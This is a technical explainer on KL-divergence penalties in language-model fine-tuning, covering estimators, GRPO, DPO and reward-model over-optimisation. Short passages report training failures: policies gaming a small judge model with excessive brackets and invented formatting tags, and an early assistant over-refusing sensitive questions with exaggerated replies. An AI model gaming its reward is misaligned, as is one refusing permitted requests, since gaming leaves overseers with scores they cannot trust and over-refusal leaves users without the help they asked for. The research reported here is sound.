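The usual estimators come from a blog post by one of the inventors of PPO, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a token drawn from the policy, let s be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

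k1 = −log s

k2 = ½ (log s)²

k3 = s − 1 − log s

k1 is the log-ratio that the 2019 code subtracts from the reward. Its average is exactly the KL divergence, so it is unbiased. But it is negative for any token that the policy has made less likely, and averaging positive and negative values that largely cancel takes many samples. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average differs from the KL divergence.

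k3 adds s − 1 to k1. Over the policy's own tokens, s averages Σ π × (π_ref/π) = 1, so the addition leaves the average unchanged. Since s is low when k1 is high, the addition also cancels some of the variation. k3 is never negative, because log s is never greater than s − 1.

The table applies all three to the earlier letter example, where the policy gives "smiled" and "sighed" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193 nats.

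| | "smiled" | "sighed" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the divergence, while those of k2 and k3 were 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats, the ratios were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, and k2 was 25% too high on average. k3 therefore looked like the best choice, although its advantage over k1 shrank as the divergence grew.

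### Estimates for whole texts

Over whole texts, k3 can be much worse than k1. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred texts, and then estimated its KL divergence from the starting model on 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

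A text with a log-ratio of 6.76 has an s of about 0.001, so its k3 is almost one nat below its k1. The missing nat must come from rare texts with a very large s. These were often negative reviews, which the original model produced readily and the trained model almost never produced. Most samples contain too few of these texts, but occasionally a single one dominates the estimate. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but having too few of the rare texts would also lower it.

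They proposed a different estimator that samples a text but computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. In the letter example, it gives 0.193 whichever word is sampled. It is unbiased, never negative and never more variable than k1. On the film reviews, its standard deviation was 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples as k1 for the same precision.

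The researchers also used this estimator in reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward. Results varied much less across five runs than with k1. They then trained 18 models with each estimator at different penalty weights, and the new estimator produced 76% of the best trade-offs between reward and KL. This is the closest test to the 2019 happiness task, though its reward came from a classifier rather than human choices.

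### In the reward or in the loss

The 2019 code subtracted the estimate from the reward, which the algorithm treats as a fixed number. The alternative is to add β times the estimate to the loss, which training minimises. Software then differentiates the estimate directly, calculating how each parameter affects its value on the sampled tokens.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) made the loss version common. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this algorithm in 2024 to train models on mathematics. It draws a group of answers to each prompt and gives every token in answer i the advantage

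Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. This replaces the value network that PPO needs. GRPO then maximises the average over tokens of

min( q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × k3

where q is the same probability ratio as in PPO and ε sets the clipping range. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the reasons for choosing k3 over k1 were its lower variance and the guarantee that it is never negative.

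### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

The average of an estimate k depends on its value for each text and on how often the policy writes that text. Training changes both, so the gradient has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k × ∇ log π]

Putting the KL estimate k in the loss gives only the E[∇k] term of the gradient, because the software differentiates the estimate but not the sampling. Putting k in the reward gives only the other term, E[k × ∇ log π].

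Suppose the policy in the letter example has one adjustable parameter, the logit log(π(smiled)/π(sighed)). As the logit increases, log π(smiled) rises at a rate of 0.2 and log π(sighed) falls at a rate of 0.8. The true gradient of the KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.2 × ln 4, or about 0.22. It is positive, so the penalty lowers the logit and moves the policy back towards an even choice.

| Estimator and place | Gradient from "smiled" | Gradient from "sighed" | Average |
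|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.094 | 0.733 | **0.22** |
| k1 in the loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| k2 in the reward | 0.022 | −0.336 | −0.05 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.094 | 0.733 | **0.22** |
| k3 in the reward | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.08 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.30 |

With k1 in the loss, the reference model does not affect the gradient. The term log π_ref is a constant, so differentiating log π − log π_ref removes it, and what remains averages to zero. The penalty then adds noise to training without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

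k3 in the reward has the wrong sign. It penalises "sighed" more than "smiled", because the policy's probability for "sighed" is further from the original in relative terms. But the policy has already made "sighed" too rare, so the penalty makes it rarer still and increases the divergence. k1 avoids this by being negative for "sighed", which gives the word a bonus.

k3 in the loss at least pulls in the right direction. Its average, 0.30, is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref, π). The next table compares it with the true gradient as the policy drifts further from the even choice.

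| Probability of "smiled" | KL(π, π_ref) | True gradient | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The two gradients agree closely when the drift is small. At a probability of 0.99, the average gradient from k3 is about eleven times as large, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of samples in which "sighed" appears. One such sample produces a gradient of 48.5 with k3, compared with 3.9 with k1 in the reward.

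*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a later DeepSeek model, notes the same weakness of k3 for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. It multiplies k3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the version of the policy that generated the text. This ratio equals 1 before the first update, but its gradient is ∇ log π, which restores the missing part. In the letter example, 0.30 − 0.08 gives the correct 0.22.

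### What a token-by-token penalty leaves out

An early word also affects how far the policy drifts later. Suppose the policy drifts by another 3 nats on average after "smiled" and not at all after "sighed". The full gradient at this word then rises by 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.48, from 0.22 to 0.70. A penalty in the loss that treats each token separately omits this 0.48, even when its gradient for each token is correct. The 2019 arrangement includes it, because each token's reward includes the penalty for the rest of the text.

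k2 in the loss gives the full gradient if the code squares the log-ratio of the whole text, but not if it squares each token's log-ratio separately. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, used the whole-text version for diffusion language models, which refine all parts of a text together instead of writing from left to right. When they trained a model on Sudoku with each estimator in the loss, k2 was stable, k1 collapsed and k3 stagnated. Over a whole text, s can become astronomically large: a log-ratio of −20 makes it about 500 million. These models provide only approximate text probabilities, however, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

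### Errors in open-source code

In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) traced the practice of differentiating a KL estimate to open-source projects, including TRL and Open Instruct, and to the published pseudocode for GRPO. They proved the results for k1, k2 and k3 in the loss, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results.

In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, they maximised a reward with k3 in the loss. The policy approached the optimum for the forward KL penalty instead of the intended target distribution. In the earlier example with three continuations, moving from the intended target to the forward KL optimum raises the probability of the joyful continuation from 0.26 to 0.73 at β = 1.

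Tang and Munos call this a bug rather than a design choice, since the forward penalty arises only from the term that Schulman added to reduce variance. Even someone who wanted a forward KL penalty would not get one for longer texts by putting k3 in the loss, because k3 applies the forward KL at each token while the policy generates the preceding text.

How much the implementation mattered in practice depended on how far the policy moved. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the correct answer. At small divergences, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient reached similar rewards at the same KL. Training with k1 in the loss led to the most KL for a given reward, as expected, since this penalty has no effect on average.

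They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The divergence started out large, and using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. Using the correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and including each token's effect on later text reduced it faster.

### Four arrangements tested on mathematics

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The algorithm scored each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same question.

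| Arrangement | Gradient correct on average? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | No | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable, with lower scores |

The two failures match the letter example, where k1 in the loss adds only noise and k3 in the reward pushes in the wrong direction. Llama's training was unstable with k1 in the loss at every β except 0.1. For Qwen, the paper's text lists β = 0.1 as stable, but a figure caption lists it as unstable.

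The researchers then compared the two stable arrangements on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6.21% higher in mathematics and 19.06% higher in science with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Llama scored 15.94% higher in mathematics and 3.65% higher in science. These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would raise a score of 40% to about 48%.

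Another experiment helps separate the effect of the gradient from that of the estimator. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient. A Qwen model trained this way for 150 steps did better than one trained with k3 in the loss alone. Of the arrangements tested, it scored best in science, while k1 in the reward remained best in mathematics.

A correct gradient may not fully explain the gap. Shah and colleagues compared the arrangements at the same β, and k3 in the loss can constrain the model more strongly at a given β. Lower values of β also gave higher scores in both stable arrangements, so part of the gap could come from a penalty that was effectively too strong. Tang and Munos compared rewards at the same KL in their Llama experiment and found little difference at small divergences. Shah and colleagues measured the entropy and forward KL of their models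 but could not explain the gap with either.

They also tested training on outdated samples, which are common in large systems where some computers generate text while others update the model. They trained Qwen3-4B on a number puzzle, using answers written by versions of the model up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or with k3 in the loss, although none of these four penalty setups gives an exact gradient on old samples.

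Old samples also affect the KL estimates. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the policy itself. On other tokens, its average is non-negative but matches neither the forward nor the reverse KL. Amini and colleagues describe a related error in open-source PPO code, which keeps using the old policy's log-ratios after the policy has changed. The resulting average is lower than the true divergence by KL(π, π_old). PPO's small updates should usually keep this gap small.

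### GRPO needs the penalty in a different place

Moving k1 into the reward does not work with every algorithm. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO normalised it, and training collapsed for all three Qwen3 models they tried. If every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales those differences to unit variance, however small β is. Shah and colleagues' main experiments did not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why k1 in the reward worked for them.

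Yao and colleagues instead normalise the rewards first. Then, for each token, they subtract β times the sum of k1 over that token and all later tokens in the answer. This keeps the effect on later text without changing how GRPO compares answers. The table shows their average results on six mathematics benchmarks, measured by the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | k3 in the loss | k1 after normalisation |
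|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.8% | 72.6% |

The correction helped the largest model considerably but slightly hurt the middle one, so a more accurate gradient did not always lead to better answers.

### Does this matter for preference rewards?

Tang and Munos, Shah and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues all used verifiable rewards in their reinforcement learning experiments. The gradient formulas hold for any reward, but applying the training results to learned preference rewards is an inference. The errors could matter more with learned rewards, because a mathematics checker scores gibberish as wrong, whereas Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep happy stories coherent. With k1 in the loss, the penalty would on average not provide that protection, even though the code would still report a sensible KL value.

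The 2019 style experiments avoided this problem by putting k1 in the reward. Their target of 10 nats over 24 tokens corresponds roughly to the 0.92 row in the table of gradients, where k3 in the loss gives a gradient more than twice as large as the intended penalty's. A β that works in one arrangement may therefore be much too strong or too weak in another.

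## Can the same result be reached without reinforcement learning?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The method, known as DPO, avoids having to estimate the KL penalty from texts that the policy writes during training, a step of reinforcement learning in which much can go wrong.

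### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the target distribution, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the gap between two scores. Both continuations follow the same prompt, so both scores contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. Let y_w be the continuation that the labeller chose and y_l the one they rejected. Replacing π* with the policy in training turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy:

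loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a gap into a probability. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) now plays the part of the score, and researchers call it the implicit reward. Dropping Z loses nothing in principle, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. The same cancellation works for a choice among four continuations, as in the 2019 experiments.

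Suppose a labeller prefers a happy continuation to a gloomy one, and β is 0.1, the paper's default.

| Continuation | log π_ref | log π | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy (chosen) | −60 | −57 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gloomy (rejected) | −55 | −56 | −1 | −0.1 |

The gap is 0.4, so the policy implies a σ(0.4), or 60%, chance that the labeller chooses the happy text, and the loss is 0.51. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was ln 2, or 0.69. The next update raises log π for the happy text and lowers it for the gloomy one, with a weight of β × (1 − 0.60). Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that text could degenerate without this weighting.

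In this example the loss has fallen, but the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the gloomy text as the happy one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats such cases as a failure of DPO, which rewards improvement relative to the reference model rather than an absolute preference for the better text. However, with a true reward gap of 0.4 and β = 0.1, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective would also leave the gloomy text 2.7 times as likely, because the original model was so much more likely to write it.

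### Positive film reviews

The paper's first experiment closely follows the 2019 sentiment task. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews from IMDb, then gave it the first two to eight tokens of a review to continue. A separate sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier ranked all six possible pairs. This produced 150,000 comparisons, far more than the 5,000 human choices used for the 2019 happiness model.

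The researchers compared DPO with PPO and several simpler methods in 22 training runs. They set β to 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 for DPO, and used KL targets of 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats for PPO. Every 100 steps they measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the starting model. DPO reached the highest reward at every KL, even compared with a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly and so avoided the errors of a learned reward model.

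PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, so PPO's lower reward must come mostly from imperfect optimisation, as in the 2019 test with a known reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives a likely reason. PPO estimates the value of each change from noisy single samples, while DPO fits a relation between two texts that can be calculated exactly. The paper also notes that no theorem guarantees a higher expected reward when the DPO loss falls.

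Using a classifier as the true reward removed most of what makes human preferences hard to learn. The classifier scores text consistently, whereas the labellers in the 2019 project often disagreed. No person judged whether the reviews were coherent, varied or pleasant to read. Since the classifier defined success, a policy that exploited its quirks would have counted as successful. The test therefore shows only that DPO optimises a known reward efficiently, not that it makes text more positive to human readers.

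DPO also did well at first in tests with human preferences. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

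Later comparisons have often favoured methods that generate new text during training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DPO performs worse when the policy's texts differ from those in the preference data, and suggests collecting comparisons on new texts during training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) attributes a substantial part of DPO's disadvantage to its lack of a reward model, which can score texts that no labeller has compared.

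### DPO over-optimises too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can over-optimise even though it has no proxy reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each loss and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 posts.

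As KL grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a small β, most runs peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d) with d = √KL, also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which they used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the pattern that win rates rise and then fall as √KL increases more firmly than they support either formula.

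The usual training statistics were poor indicators of the decline. For DPO, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons were both only weakly related to the win rate, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss could easily keep one that was past its peak. Some of the drift was in length, a simple feature that the smallest model extrapolated most strongly, but correcting for length did not stop the decline.

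### Why β does not limit the drift

In DPO, β sets how large a log-ratio the policy needs to fit a given preference, but it does not penalize the policy for the KL divergence on text it generates.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains that when one text wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the rejected text's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. This is because no finite gap produces a 100% preference. A text can win every comparison by chance. In the letter example, suppose people prefer "smiled" to "sighed" 80% of the time. With β = 1 and enough labels, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With only five labels, there is a 33% chance that all five favour "smiled", and the best fit is then a policy that never writes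 "sighed".

Training an ordinary reward model on the same five labels would also push its scores towards infinity. In practice, regularisation and limited training keep the scores finite, so the KL penalty can limit how far the language model moves from its starting point. DPO loses this protection. IPO, proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, restores some of it by setting a fixed target for the log-ratio gap. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues tested in 2024, the loss is (β × log-ratio gap − 1)². With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 10 nats and rises again beyond that.

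Texts outside the data cause a separate problem. Suppose one labeller prefers "smiled", another prefers "sighed", and no labeller has seen a third continuation, which is gibberish.

| Policy | "smiled" | "sighed" | Gibberish | DPO loss | KL(π, π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Drifted policy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.693 | 6.7 |

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two compared words' probabilities, so it is equally low for both policies. In reinforcement learning, 98% of the drifted policy's samples would be gibberish, and each would receive a large penalty.

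Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen in training as well as in theory. They trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data, and the preferred path often became less likely. In language models, too, the chosen and rejected texts often both become less likely. This is not always harmful, since the best answer may be one that no labeller saw, and a network can sometimes infer it from the others.

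Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that a DPO policy's KL can be infinite even when its implicit reward is accurate on average for the original model's texts. This requires texts to which the original model gives zero probability. Real language models rarely give exactly zero, but the divergence can still be very large. The optimum of the penalised objective, by contrast, has a limit. If all learned rewards lie between −R and R, moving away from the original model can gain at most 2R, so the optimum never pays a larger penalty than that:

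KL(π, π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats.

Song and colleagues then added a KL penalty to DPO. They estimate the penalty from texts that the policy generates during training, and it needs no new labels or reward model. The table shows results for Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
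| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO with sampled KL penalty | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO with sampled KL penalty | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

The penalty reduced drift and improved the summaries, though PPO still had higher win rates in comparable experiments. Even 49 nats of drift is far more than the 14 to 18 nats of the final policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained on the same kind of task.

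Other remedies, such as the chi-squared penalty in χPO, change the loss without generating text. Their guarantees assume that the developer either knows which distribution produced the compared texts or has a reference model that this distribution covers well. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes that assumption by training an ensemble of policies and combining them pessimistically.

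### Steering the original model as it writes

Another approach leaves the model's weights alone and changes its probabilities during generation. Best-of-n sampling does this by selecting among finished texts. A finer method adjusts each token as the model writes:

log p(token) = log π_ref(token) + w × s(token) + constant

Here s scores how well a token suits the attribute, and w sets the strength. If "smiled" scores 1 and "sighed" scores −1, a w of 0.69 changes equal probabilities for the two words to 80% and 20%, and doubling w changes them to 94% and 6%. The formula resembles the one for the target distribution, but it weights one token at a time. A cheerful word can begin a sentence that turns out negative, so s would have to predict the rest of the text to reproduce the target exactly.

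Adding words to the prompt also shifts the probabilities. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, use this to match the style of individual users. Their method starts with a list of 42 attributes, such as "Vivid", "Humor" and "Concise", and a user's past choices between pairs of texts. For each past choice, it looks for the three attributes A that maximise

log π(y_w | x, A) − log π(y_l | x, A)

This is DPO's log-ratio gap with the prompted model in place of the trained policy. The reference terms drop out because they are the same for every attribute set A. The search adds one attribute at a time, which takes 123 evaluations, while testing every possible set of three would take 11,480. When the user sends a new prompt, the method finds their most similar earlier prompt and appends that prompt's three attributes to the new one.

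Yu and colleagues tested this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On PRISM, a dataset with about 20 comparisons per user, the method identified the text that the user preferred in 66% to 67% of new pairs, compared with 55% to 59% for putting the user's whole history in the prompt. The researchers also generated summaries, and Gemini-3-Flash judged whether each one suited the user's history better than the unsteered model's version. In the table below, Drift is an earlier method that adjusts token scores with the help of a smaller model, and the last method fits a reward model to each user's choices.

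| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT | 73.8% | 78.2% | 72.1% |
| Drift | 68.3% | 66.3% | 68.9% |
| Personal reward model | 64.3% | 67.3% | 71.3% |

Each figure is based on about 150 prompts from ten users, so the sampling error is nearly 4 percentage points and the differences for Qwen are too small to be meaningful. With Qwen, the personal reward model also predicted choices between summaries slightly better than EXACT did, at 60.8% compared with 60.3%. The experiments tested personal style, not positive sentiment, and did not include a model trained with DPO or reinforcement learning on the same choices.

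### Cost, control and the same labels

| | PPO with a KL penalty | DPO | Steering during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks needed for training | Policy, value estimate, reward model, reference model | Policy, reference model | None for EXACT; some methods train a scorer |
| New text during training | Millions of continuations in 2019 | None | None |
| Extra cost per text in use | None | None | 5% of generation time for EXACT; more for methods that run extra models |
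| Changing the strength | Retrain with another β or KL target | Retrain with another β | Change w or the prompt |

For a fixed attribute that every user wants, training once is likely to take less compute in the long run. Steering is more practical when the attribute changes from one request to the next. Steering with token scores can be adjusted continuously, but EXACT can only be adjusted by adding or removing words, and going beyond about five attributes brought little benefit. EXACT also needs a model that already follows instructions about style, which GPT-2 as released did not.

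None of these methods corrects mistakes in the comparisons. If labellers reward copying or length, PPO learns that preference through the reward model and DPO learns it directly. EXACT can pick the wrong attributes for the same reason, but a person can read the three words it picks and remove a wrong one.

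## Do current training runs still use the penalty, and what can replace it?

Developers who train on learned preference rewards usually keep a KL penalty, though often a small one. Many who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards have dropped it. The August 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the penalty as typical of RLHF. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes omitting it as common practice in training for mathematics.

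### Small penalties on learned rewards

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI set β to 0.02. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the model did poorly when β was 0 or 2 and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. This is direct evidence that some penalty helped when the reward was learned.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used a β of only 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points. A reward difference of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. The researchers thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

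Early versions of their assistant gave the same exaggerated replies to all remotely sensitive questions, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness, which a model can achieve by refusing, and under-optimised for helpfulness. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of prompts aimed at helpfulness.

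A better reward model can justify a weaker penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05 with most reward models, but lowered it to 0.0325 for 70-billion-parameter models, which are harder to exploit. Smaller reward models did not benefit from the reduction.

### Reasoning models without a penalty

In March 2025, two projects published detailed recipes for training reasoning models with no KL penalty. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO with a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the reward, with one in the loss, and with neither. The version with neither had the best average score on mathematics and science tests, needed no reference model, and had one fewer setting to tune.

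*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a model must move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. Its recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50%. The paper attributes this gain to five other changes and does not test removing the penalty separately, so *Open-Reasoner-Zero* provides better evidence on the effect of removing it.

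Other developers also dropped the KL loss. *MiMo* (2025), from Xiaomi, reports that training was no less stable without it. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports neither instability nor over-optimisation after removing it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports dropping it because the policy and reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs.

Some developers kept the penalty. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a β of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that many of these projects tried to reproduce. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 used a penalty based on the squared log-ratio (k2). DeepSeek's later report found that different subjects benefited from different penalty strengths.

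| Model or project | Reward | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Mainly verifiable | β = 0.001 |
| Kimi k1.5 (2025) | Mainly verifiable | Yes |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) | Verifiable | None |
| DAPO (2025) | Verifiable | None |
| MiMo (2025) | Verifiable | None |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Verifiable, extended to general subjects | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Verifiable for reasoning and agents; a language-model judge with rubrics for general tasks | Varies; weak or none for mathematics |
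| Aryabhata 2 (2026) | Verifiable | None |

It is less clear whether Alibaba's Qwen models are trained with a KL penalty. Lu and colleagues list GSPO, the Qwen team's algorithm, among those that removed the KL term. But the GSPO paper omits the term from its formulas for brevity, so Qwen's training runs may still have used one.

### Why the type of reward matters

A KL penalty can become very large for long answers. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and drifts from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token, or 500 nats in total. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a penalty in the reward would subtract 10 points, ten times the reward for a correct answer. Even a β of 0.001 would subtract half a point. Huang and colleagues note that reasoning projects often put the penalty in the loss to avoid penalising length.

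The KL penalty is also less necessary with a verifiable reward, because a program that compares final answers remains accurate however unusual the text becomes, whereas a learned reward may not.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of reward on the same school mathematics problems. One reward used rules to check the answer and its format. For the other, a small language model was given the correct answer and scored the policy's response from 1 to 5. The table shows how many test problems two sizes of Qwen 2.5 actually solved.

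| Training | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

When rules supplied the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score and made little difference to the larger one's. When a judge model supplied the reward, the larger model solved almost no problems without a penalty. Without regularisation, models learned to get high scores from the judge by adding excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. The judge had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably be harder to exploit.

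Whether a story is happy cannot be checked against an answer key, so the reward has to come from people or from a model that imitates their judgement. That reward may also fail to measure coherence, as it did in the 2019 experiments. Training for style may therefore still need a KL penalty, even though there is evidence that mathematics training works without one.

A model can earn a verifiable reward for a correct final answer even if its reasoning switches between languages or runs on too long. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a length penalty and a reward for language consistency. Unlike a KL penalty, these address specific problems without discouraging every other change in the model's outputs.

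### Limiting the speed of training

In 2022, Jacob Hilton, a co-author of that year's study of over-optimisation, argued that a well-tuned PPO can work with no KL penalty in the reward. PPO already limits how much the policy changes in each update. He expected any method to work at the small amounts of optimisation then common, if it raised the reward reasonably well and controlled how much the policy changed.

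This fits the finding that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. But PPO's limit controls only how fast the model changes, so someone still has to stop training in time.

A low learning rate and large batches, with 64 answers to each of 128 questions, probably helped keep *Open-Reasoner-Zero* stable by making the policy's changes small and reliable. PPO's clipping cannot explain the stability, because Hu and colleagues made only one policy update per batch. At the start of that update, the policy is the same as the one that wrote the text, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

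### Resetting the reference model

Another approach keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves from the latest copy, so the policy can gradually move further from the original model.

If training reaches the exact optimum in each round, the effect is easy to calculate. The first round multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r/β), apart from rescaling. The second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, the policy is

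π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β)

The result after k rounds is the optimum for a single round with a penalty weight of β/k. In the earlier example with neutral, cheerful and joyful continuations, one round at β = 2 gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. A second round gives 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, the same as one round at β = 1.

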